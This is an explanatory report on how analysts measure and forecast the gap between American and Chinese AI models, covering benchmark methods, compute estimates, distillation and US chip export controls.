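# Forecasts of the US–China AI gap and their effect on races and export controls

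## What a "months behind" claim means and how it can change the outcome

The US–China AI gap is the distance between the best AI models built by American companies and the best built by Chinese companies. Analysts usually express it in time, saying that China is "six months behind" or "a year behind". US officials cite such figures when they argue over which computer chips American firms may sell to China, and AI companies cite them when they argue over how fast to develop AI. Some of the figures describe the present and others predict the future. People act on both, so a forecast of a rival's strength may help produce the race it describes. During the Cold War, US forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles proved far too high and helped justify an American buildup.

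Claims about the gap in 2026 are hard to reconcile. On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models then publicly available. In mid-July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months.

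The US lead probably did not vanish in eleven weeks and then return slightly larger, although these reports give that impression when read in order. CAISI had scored many models on a set of tests that it fixed in advance. Axios relied on two rankings from the evaluator Arena and on Kimi K3's low price. Ahmed was writing about models that did not exist yet, and the nine months that looked like a Chinese setback in November would have been one month more than CAISI's spring figure.

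### Measurement, forecast and judgement

A "months behind" claim can be a measurement of today's gap, a forecast of a later gap, or a judgement about what the gap allows one side to do. CAISI's eight-month figure was a measurement. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a forecast when it argued that the US and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they closed the loopholes in their chip rules and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. The forecast was conditional on those two steps, which Anthropic wanted its readers to take.

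Estimates of the US lead tend to come with a judgement about what it means, but the judgement does not follow from the number. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a similar lead, six to seven months, but concludes that the US could slow down and probably stay ahead, because Chinese developers make so much of their progress by following American ones.

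Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he holds that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Testing AI models could not provide one, because the answer depends on what people fear China would do with the lead.

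Claims about the gap are also hard to compare because some sources give it as a percentage instead of in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at about 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Futurism quoted a similar figure, 2.7 percent in March, from Stanford University's annual report on AI. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. A 3 percent gap is six months of progress if that score rises by half a percent a month, but only one month if it rises by 3 percent a month. So "3 percent" and "seven months" can both accurately describe the gap between the same models.

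### Looking back and looking forward

Even claims stated in months can refer to two different quantities. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

Suppose that on 1 January 2030 the leader releases a model that scores 100, and on 1 July it releases one that scores 130. The follower releases its own 100-point model on 1 September. On that day, the backward-looking gap is eight months, measured between two known release dates. The forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches 130, which remains an estimate until that happens. If a forecaster expects it to happen on 1 June 2031, the gap is nine months.

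The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they diverge when the speeds differ. If the backward-looking gap is *B* months and the follower from now on moves at a fraction *r* of the leader's past speed, the forward-looking gap is *B*/*r* months. With *B* at eight and *r* at one half, it is sixteen months. A policy that halves the follower's speed therefore doubles the forward-looking gap on the day it takes effect, before any test of released models could show a change. This is how the press in November could expect a wider gap without any new measurement.

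The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both gaps for Kimi K3 the day after its release. The backward-looking gap was between four and five and a half months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced on 7 April 2026. The trend reaches that score on 7 March 2027, and the article gives the gap as eleven months, counted from the American model's release. Counted from the article's publication in mid-July, the same forecast gives less than eight months. Both starting points are valid, but a reader who sees only "eleven months" cannot tell which one the forecaster chose.

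Release dates are a rough guide to how advanced each country's models are. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead implied by public releases.

### Companies, chips and governments

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 80,000 Hours divides Chinese developers into large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot is also a start-up. Most of the Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and this makes it hard to earn money from them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

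Chinese developers also have much less compute, the computing power used to train and run models. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that puts the American advantage at roughly sixteenfold. Chinese developers make up some of the difference through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of the best chips come from the American company Nvidia. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend line. But China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, as the consultant Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI", for superintelligence, is the outlet's term for AI).

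An export control limits that supply by forbidding companies to sell a listed product to a given country or customer without a licence, which the government can refuse. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, describes how a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in another country's data centre.

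A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of how much calculation chips can do. The rule also covers access through a middleman, and a data centre that already has the chips may need permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese customer. To show that they did not "know", sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not provide this information, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping the chips.

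It is not clear that Beijing is racing to build the most advanced AI. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise output in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which can conflict with getting the best models soon.

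### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A public prediction about human affairs becomes part of the situation it is about, so it can change the outcome. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. The essay's main example is an invented bank in 1932, which is sound when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their savings, and because no bank can pay everyone at once, the bank is insolvent by the end of the following day.

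Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as "a false definition of the situation" and then lead people to behave in a way that makes it true. The initial falsehood matters because the prophet will later cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote. He calls it a "suicidal prophecy", in which people hear the prediction, change course, and so prevent it from coming true. The forecaster then looks foolish, perhaps undeservedly. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, recounts how other scholars have since renamed or rediscovered the idea several times, including the philosopher Karl Popper, who called it the "Oedipus effect".

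We can rarely show that the belief behind an AI forecast was false to begin with, so looser terms are more practical. A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. It is self-fulfilling if people's reactions raise that chance and self-defeating if they lower it. Proving either one requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. Merton could stipulate that the bank in his example was sound, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without American chip controls.

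Merton also gave the example of two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. The people who believe the rumour about the bank make it true themselves, whereas the outcome between two countries also depends on a rival that has different interests and may not react as the believer expects.

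### From estimate to new gap

For a forecast of the gap to affect the gap itself, five things have to happen. Someone publishes an estimate, officials come to believe it or some version of it, they adopt a policy based on it, the rival responds, and that response produces a new gap, which analysts then measure. Any of these steps can fail, and different evidence bears on each.

| Link | What would support it | What would break it |
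|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A dated figure that existed before the decision | A figure that officials picked out after they had decided |
| Belief | Officials change their view when the estimates change | Officials hold the same view whatever the estimates |
| Policy | Records in which officials give the gap as a reason for a new course | The same policy already under way for other reasons |
| Rival's response | Chinese firms or officials change plans after the policy and because of it | The change began earlier, or continues when the US loosens its rules |
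| New gap | The gap moves after the response, by an unchanged method of measurement | Something else moved it, or the method changed |

Present evidence suggests that beliefs about the gap do not closely follow measurements of it. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 and have never held the lead, yet Qian observes that talk of China "catching up" or even winning has continued throughout. Qian argues that people also count other things, such as China's electricity supply or its number of engineers, and that fear of losing makes them receptive to selected evidence. Single events seem to influence people more than averages do. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Sacks went from estimating a US lead of six to nine months to describing near parity within weeks, after Zhipu released one strong model. The episode shows how quickly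 an informed person's view can change, but it is little evidence of how policy gets made, because Sacks had left the White House by then.

It is harder to observe whether beliefs about the gap change policy. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The announcement contains no estimate of the gap. Officials seldom give every motive in a press release, and they may well have had Kimi K3 in mind. But the US government had already restricted chip sales for four years, so it had reason to close a loophole whether China was three or twelve months behind.

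The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed insiders, describes Moonshot seeking computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the new rule, but an episode from January fits that explanation less well. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration changed its rules in a way that could have let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Chinese customs officials at first blocked them. The historian Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that Beijing had reasons to look as if it was refusing, because this could push its companies towards domestic chips and persuade Washington that China could do without American ones. So Beijing's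 support for its own chip industry continues when the US relaxes its controls, although years of earlier bans may be why it distrusts American supply.

The new gap has two causes, the chip rule and American companies' defences against distillation. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and is late. One of the insiders attributes part of that delay to the companies' increasingly effective defences. Training was already behind schedule before the chip rule could have had much effect, though the rule may delay the model further, into 2027. Anyone who later finds a wider gap will have to work out how much of it came from government policy and how much from OpenAI and Anthropic protecting their products.

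### Why the effect could run either way

If Washington believes that China is catching up and tightens its export controls, the controls could hold China back and make the forecast wrong. Moonshot, for example, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

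The same controls also give Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips, and Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, American controls will be much less effective, and China may close the gap later with chips that Washington cannot withhold. The forecast would then have helped to make itself true. The gap could be wider in 2027 and narrower some years later, so whether a forecast proves right depends on when one checks it.

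Reassuring forecasts can also affect the outcome they predict. A government that believes its lead is safe may see little harm in selling chips to the follower. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the report that gave the 890,000 figure, expected the January change to boost China's AI capabilities significantly. Enough sales of that kind would shrink the lead.

A forecast that China is about to catch up can also lead to a race even if China never does. After Kimi K3, Axios described the Trump administration's choice between stricter safety rules, which might slow American labs just as China sped up, and looser ones, which would raise the risk of releasing something dangerous. Suppose the administration expects China to catch up and chooses speed. American companies pull further ahead, and Beijing responds by spending more on its own chips and models. Each government can then cite the other's effort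 to justify its own, although the original forecast was wrong.

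## Benchmark measurements of the gap

Most measurements of the gap start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks given to many models and marked in the same way. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. To convert scores into a gap in months, an analyst picks the benchmarks, combines each model's results into one number for its ability, and plots the ability of each country's best models against their release dates. The backward-looking gap is the horizontal distance between the two countries' models on that chart. Depending on the choices made at each step, one analyst's estimates for a single model ranged from six weeks to eleven months.

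### From scores to months

Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and few models have been tested on all of them, so averaging percentages would be a poor way to combine the results. Item response theory, a method from school testing, addresses both problems by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Analysts can then compare a model tested only on hard benchmarks with one tested only on easy ones, provided enough other models were tested on both.

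CAISI uses the simplest version. A model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), work out as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

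CAISI rescales this scale so that a 400-point difference corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

How large the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 looks depends on the difficulty of the task. On tasks where DeepSeek succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time, and where DeepSeek succeeds 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 percent of the time. But if DeepSeek already solves 95 percent of a benchmark, GPT-5.5 can score at most five points higher. The gap therefore barely shows on CAISI's three sets of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 percent.

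DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. If the two models were exactly equal, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek was 28 points either way, equivalent to only two weeks of progress at that rate. But the margin covers only chance variation within the benchmarks CAISI chose, and other benchmarks can produce a very different estimate of the gap.

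### CAISI's evaluations and the choice of benchmarks

In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI's estimate of the gap is six months longer, largely because it used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and Opus 4.6 got 91. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro got 44 percent on it and Opus 4.6 got 60. V4 Pro was also 17 points behind on the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Poor setup of V4 Pro is unlikely to explain these differences, because CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result.

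CAISI, a US government agency, could be accused of choosing tests on which a Chinese model does badly, but it says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not select any of them by their results. That rules out picking tests because the model scored badly on them, but a set chosen in advance can still be unbalanced. scaling01, criticizing a different index, argues that nobody should set benchmark weights by hand. The criticism also applies to CAISI, which gave abstract puzzles the same weight as all of software engineering. CAISI has a good reason to keep PortBench private, since developers could train on a public version, but outsiders must therefore take an important part of the result on trust.

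CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, overall. In cyber (finding and exploiting security flaws), it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Zhipu had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that narrowing probably came from a change in benchmarks. The May set covered five domains and included abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek had done badly. For July, CAISI dropped the puzzles and added a hacking benchmark. Both Chinese models took eight other benchmarks, and on seven of them their scores were within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the eighth, a separate set of hacking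 challenges, where it scored 39 percent to DeepSeek's 32. Since GLM-5.2 was barely better than DeepSeek's model and came out almost two months later, it should have been further behind the American models.

A single ability score can also hide large differences between subjects. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93 percent to 92 percent. But it solved only 40 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

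Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American agency, CAISI, tested it jointly a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into full attacks, which let them run any code they liked on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. The second test was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29.

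UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months. They had run only some of their usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the browser benchmark alone, so the score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The results are still hard to reconcile with the claim, made that month, that China had erased the American lead.

According to NDTV, UK AISI found that the earlier models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap tended to be larger on longer tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi quotes UK AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 got as far on the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older that was not at the frontier in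 cyber even when it was released.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI publishes the other main series. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but treats each benchmark as a unit and estimates how hard it is and how steeply scores on it rise with ability. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

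Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Calculated for every day since 2023, the gap averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The high came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

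That series ends in December 2025. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 gives an average gap of about six months for the first eight months of 2026. In late November, Ahmed cited a newer Epoch estimate that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On this measure, the gap in 2026 has been near or slightly below its long-run average.

The gap varies much more from day to day. It grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops immediately. By Epoch's rule and its September scores, China was 7.1 months behind on 15 July 2026. Kimi K3 came out the next day, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it was back up to 5.9 months. People pay most attention to the gap just after a strong Chinese release, when it is smallest.

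Epoch, using a different method, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to the same American model as CAISI did. It scored DeepSeek's model at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, close enough to count as equal. The gap in months depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-5's release gives eight and a half months. Epoch counts from the day an American company released something better, which was GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and gets six and a half. Epoch also scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost two points higher than DeepSeek's model. With K2.6 as China's best model, the national gap that week was about five months. "Eight months" was therefore a fair description of DeepSeek's model but probably too long for China as a whole.

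### One model, seven estimates

scaling01 worked out Kimi K3's distance from the American frontier in several ways. Artificial Analysis, whose index appears in the first two rows, is a company that compares AI models.

| Method | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI estimate, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
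| ECI estimate, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Looking forward, if Moonshot keeps to its own trend | 8.6 |
| Looking forward, if Zhipu keeps to its own trend | 8.8 |
| Looking forward, trend of China's best models | 11 |

The gap between the nearest US and Chinese models is roughly three times as large on ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index's weight goes to short coding problems and to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The index also doesn't adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly.

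Kimi K3 is strong in the areas that index weights most heavily. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks; 24 tested agents or vision, and none tested cyber capabilities. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's early results.

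Within each index, the result also depends on how one treats the time between releases. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from the weaker model gives a gap of 5.3 months, which is slightly too long, and counting from the stronger one gives 4.4, which is slightly too short. The alternative is to draw a straight line through each country's best models and measure the gap between the lines. This removes the effect of who happened to release a model most recently, but it would also hide a real jump by Moonshot until other Chinese models made similar gains.

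The last three rows are forward-looking gaps to Claude Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement. The target score is an estimate, because Anthropic published a score only on its own version of the index and scaling01 had to convert it. The plausible range for the converted score was 158 to 166, a difference equal to more than half a year of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

The calculation needs checking because its author, scaling01, is anonymous and was working from one day of results. Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 computed a provisional score of 155.5 from the first benchmarks available. By September, Epoch AI had scored it at 157.3, but American scores had also risen, with Claude Fable 5 going from 160 to 162.5. Kimi K3 was still between the same two models, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged.

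The trend line gives a slightly smaller gap, because Epoch's frontier line, which consists entirely of American models, passes Kimi K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February 2026, five months before the model's release. scaling01 got 6.1 months by comparing the American line with a Chinese line that includes weaker models than Kimi K3. Epoch's 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, and the frontier line passed those values about seven and three months before the release. Five months is therefore the best single figure for Kimi K3, but on this evidence alone it could be off by two months either way. thezvi, who allowed for how the model performed outside benchmarks, guessed six months.

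### The 2.7 percent gap

Stanford's annual report, the AI Index, gives a gap of 2.7 percent, which sounds much smaller than five or six months. The figure comes from Arena, a website that shows users two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The best American model was rated 1503 and the best Chinese model 1464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

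That percentage has no meaning, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1000 points to every model's Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1000 would raise it to 8.4 percent, but neither would change any prediction about which model wins. The same calculation on Epoch's index would put the original GPT-4, from March 2023, only 22 percent behind Claude Fable 5.

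On Arena's chess-style rating scale, a 39-point lead means that users who had a preference chose the American model about 56 percent of the time, or 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)). The two models were therefore close on the requests people happened to make, but many ordinary requests are too easy to separate two good models. A model could win 44 percent of these comparisons and still fail at most of the tasks on which the best models have recently improved.

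Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar-looking figure of 3 percent from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The figure compares scores on the benchmark LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. LiveBench does have a real zero, so the percentage is legitimate, but it shrinks as both models approach full marks. DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Bloomberg Intelligence also found that the gap had fallen from 15 percent earlier in the year. The gap can shrink like this even if the follower stays just as many months behind, because the leader runs out of room to improve its score.

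### Sources of error

Developers train towards public benchmarks. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it is industry standard for companies to buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. American companies do this too, so it distorts the measured gap only if one side does more of it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. DeepSeek's weaker results on non-public tests fit this explanation. Distillation from American models may have a similar effect. Moonshot also ran every benchmark for Kimi K3 at the model's maximum effort setting. As thezvi points out, this usually meant that K3 produced far more text per answer than the American models did in similar tests.

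Testers can also overstate the gap. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A tester who did not know about the prompt would have made the Chinese model look worse. For the American models, CAISI switched off some of the safeguards that make the public versions refuse dangerous requests. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but members of the public trying the same hacking tasks would find a smaller American advantage.

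The measured gap depends on whether models are dated from their release or from their first internal use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from February instead of April would lengthen scaling01's eleven-month gap to more than twelve months. Chinese companies also use their models internally before release, so only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. No developer publishes internal access dates for all its models, so scaling01 used release dates.

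Readers can also mistake the gap between open-weight and closed models for the gap between China and the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Someone could easily misquote this as a fall from Epoch's seven-month figure for China.

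Much of the difference comes from Epoch's more generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model only had to score higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

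Epoch's estimates of past gaps can change, because it recalculates all its scores whenever new results come in. In its December 2025 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 1.7 points below OpenAI's o3, too far to count as equal under Epoch's rule. China was thus 6.7 months behind when Moonshot released the model in November 2025. In the September 2026 data, the difference is just under one point, so the two models count as equal and the gap for that same day in November 2025 is 4.9 months.

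The Artificial Analysis index changed more abruptly. In July 2026, it ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September, Kimi K3 was ninth, and The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) attributes the fall to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. That part of the change reflects real competition, but rank is a poor measure of the gap, since six slightly better models lower a model's rank as much as six much better ones. In late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method again, Ahmed reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

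Separating progress from the effect of the new method requires scoring July's models by November's method. Suppose an American and a Chinese model scored 60 and 55 under the old method and score 50 and 40 under the new one. The change of method has widened the gap from five points to ten. If a new American model then scores 58, the gap becomes 18 points, but only the last eight come from progress. The actual 18-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a valid comparison of the two models in November, but subtracting July's gap from it would not show how far the US had pulled ahead.

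### What a month is worth

Even an accurately measured gap in months can mislead, because AI does not improve at a constant speed. Epoch AI finds that frontier scores rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Scores have since risen by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag now means a gap of about 8 points, up from 3.5.

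As a result, the gap can shrink in months while growing in points. When DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, it was three points below the best American model, and by Epoch's rule and its September 2026 scores, China was almost 14 months behind. The gap in months was so long because American models had improved little in the year after GPT-4. On the day Kimi K3 came out, China was five points behind but only 4.4 months behind, less than a third of the earlier gap in months.

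The leader's advantage can also be expressed as a difference in the length of tasks that models can do. The research group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a seven-month lag is almost two doublings, or nearly a fourfold difference. If the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 20 hours, the follower's can handle tasks that take about five. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the same lag would mean only a twofold difference.

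UK AISI put the lag in cyber at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in 2026, so the midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half. thezvi commented that the gap was shorter in months but that "the months are denser now", and judged that roughly the same amount of progress separated the two sides. That would be exactly right only if the doubling time had fallen from about 5.2 months to 3.6. The lag in months is the right measure for a government that wants to know how soon China will have a given capability, but it is a poor guide to how much more American models can do today.

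## Estimates from computing power and copying, and forecasts of the future lead

Benchmarks can show that a Chinese model matches an American one from six months earlier, but not why the gap exists or how it would change if Washington changed its rules. To answer those questions, analysts compare how much compute each side has, convert the difference into months, and estimate how many of those months Chinese developers recover by following the Americans. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on a calculation of this kind by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that China is about 13 months behind on compute alone and that distillation recovers about half of that.

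### Turning compute into months

ChinaTalk describes a calculation by IFP in which the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP concludes that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past.

The conversion implies a particular speed of progress. Suppose that a year of progress at the frontier is worth as much as multiplying compute by *g*. A follower with 1/*R* of the leader's compute then trails by

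months = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

With *R* at 16 and a result of 13 months, *g* is 16^(12/13), or about 13. Better training methods provide part of this growth, so American companies do not need 13 times as many chips every year to sustain it. If compute grew fourfold in a year and better methods tripled what each chip could achieve, the combined gain would be twelvefold.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. The formula also assumes that developers in both countries use equally good methods at any given date.

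IFP's ratio of 16 is much higher than most comparisons of the two countries' total compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the US 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, about five to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts the ratio at roughly seven. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill, cites Epoch AI data showing that the US received about 72 percent of the AI compute supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. These figures do not contradict IFP's, since national totals include chips that the leading labs do not control. Calculating a ratio for the labs requires an estimate of who is using which chips.

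The speed of progress is also open to dispute. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a year of progress would be worth three to ten times the compute. The table applies both speeds to the different ratios.

| Compute ratio | Months behind, at IFP's speed | Months behind, at Astral Codex Ten's speed |
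|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 | 8 to 17 |
| 7 to 1 | 9 | 10 to 20 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 | 12 to 24 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 14 to 29 |

With a compute ratio of five to one and IFP's speed, compute explains the whole seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measures, leaving nothing for distillation to explain. With a ratio of 16 to one and the slowest speed, almost two years remain to be explained. The choice of ratio and speed therefore largely determines how important copying appears.

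China's chips are hard to count because many were obtained secretly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made for China, which together had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of units. Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia designed these cards for gaming and design work, and they fall just under the export limits.

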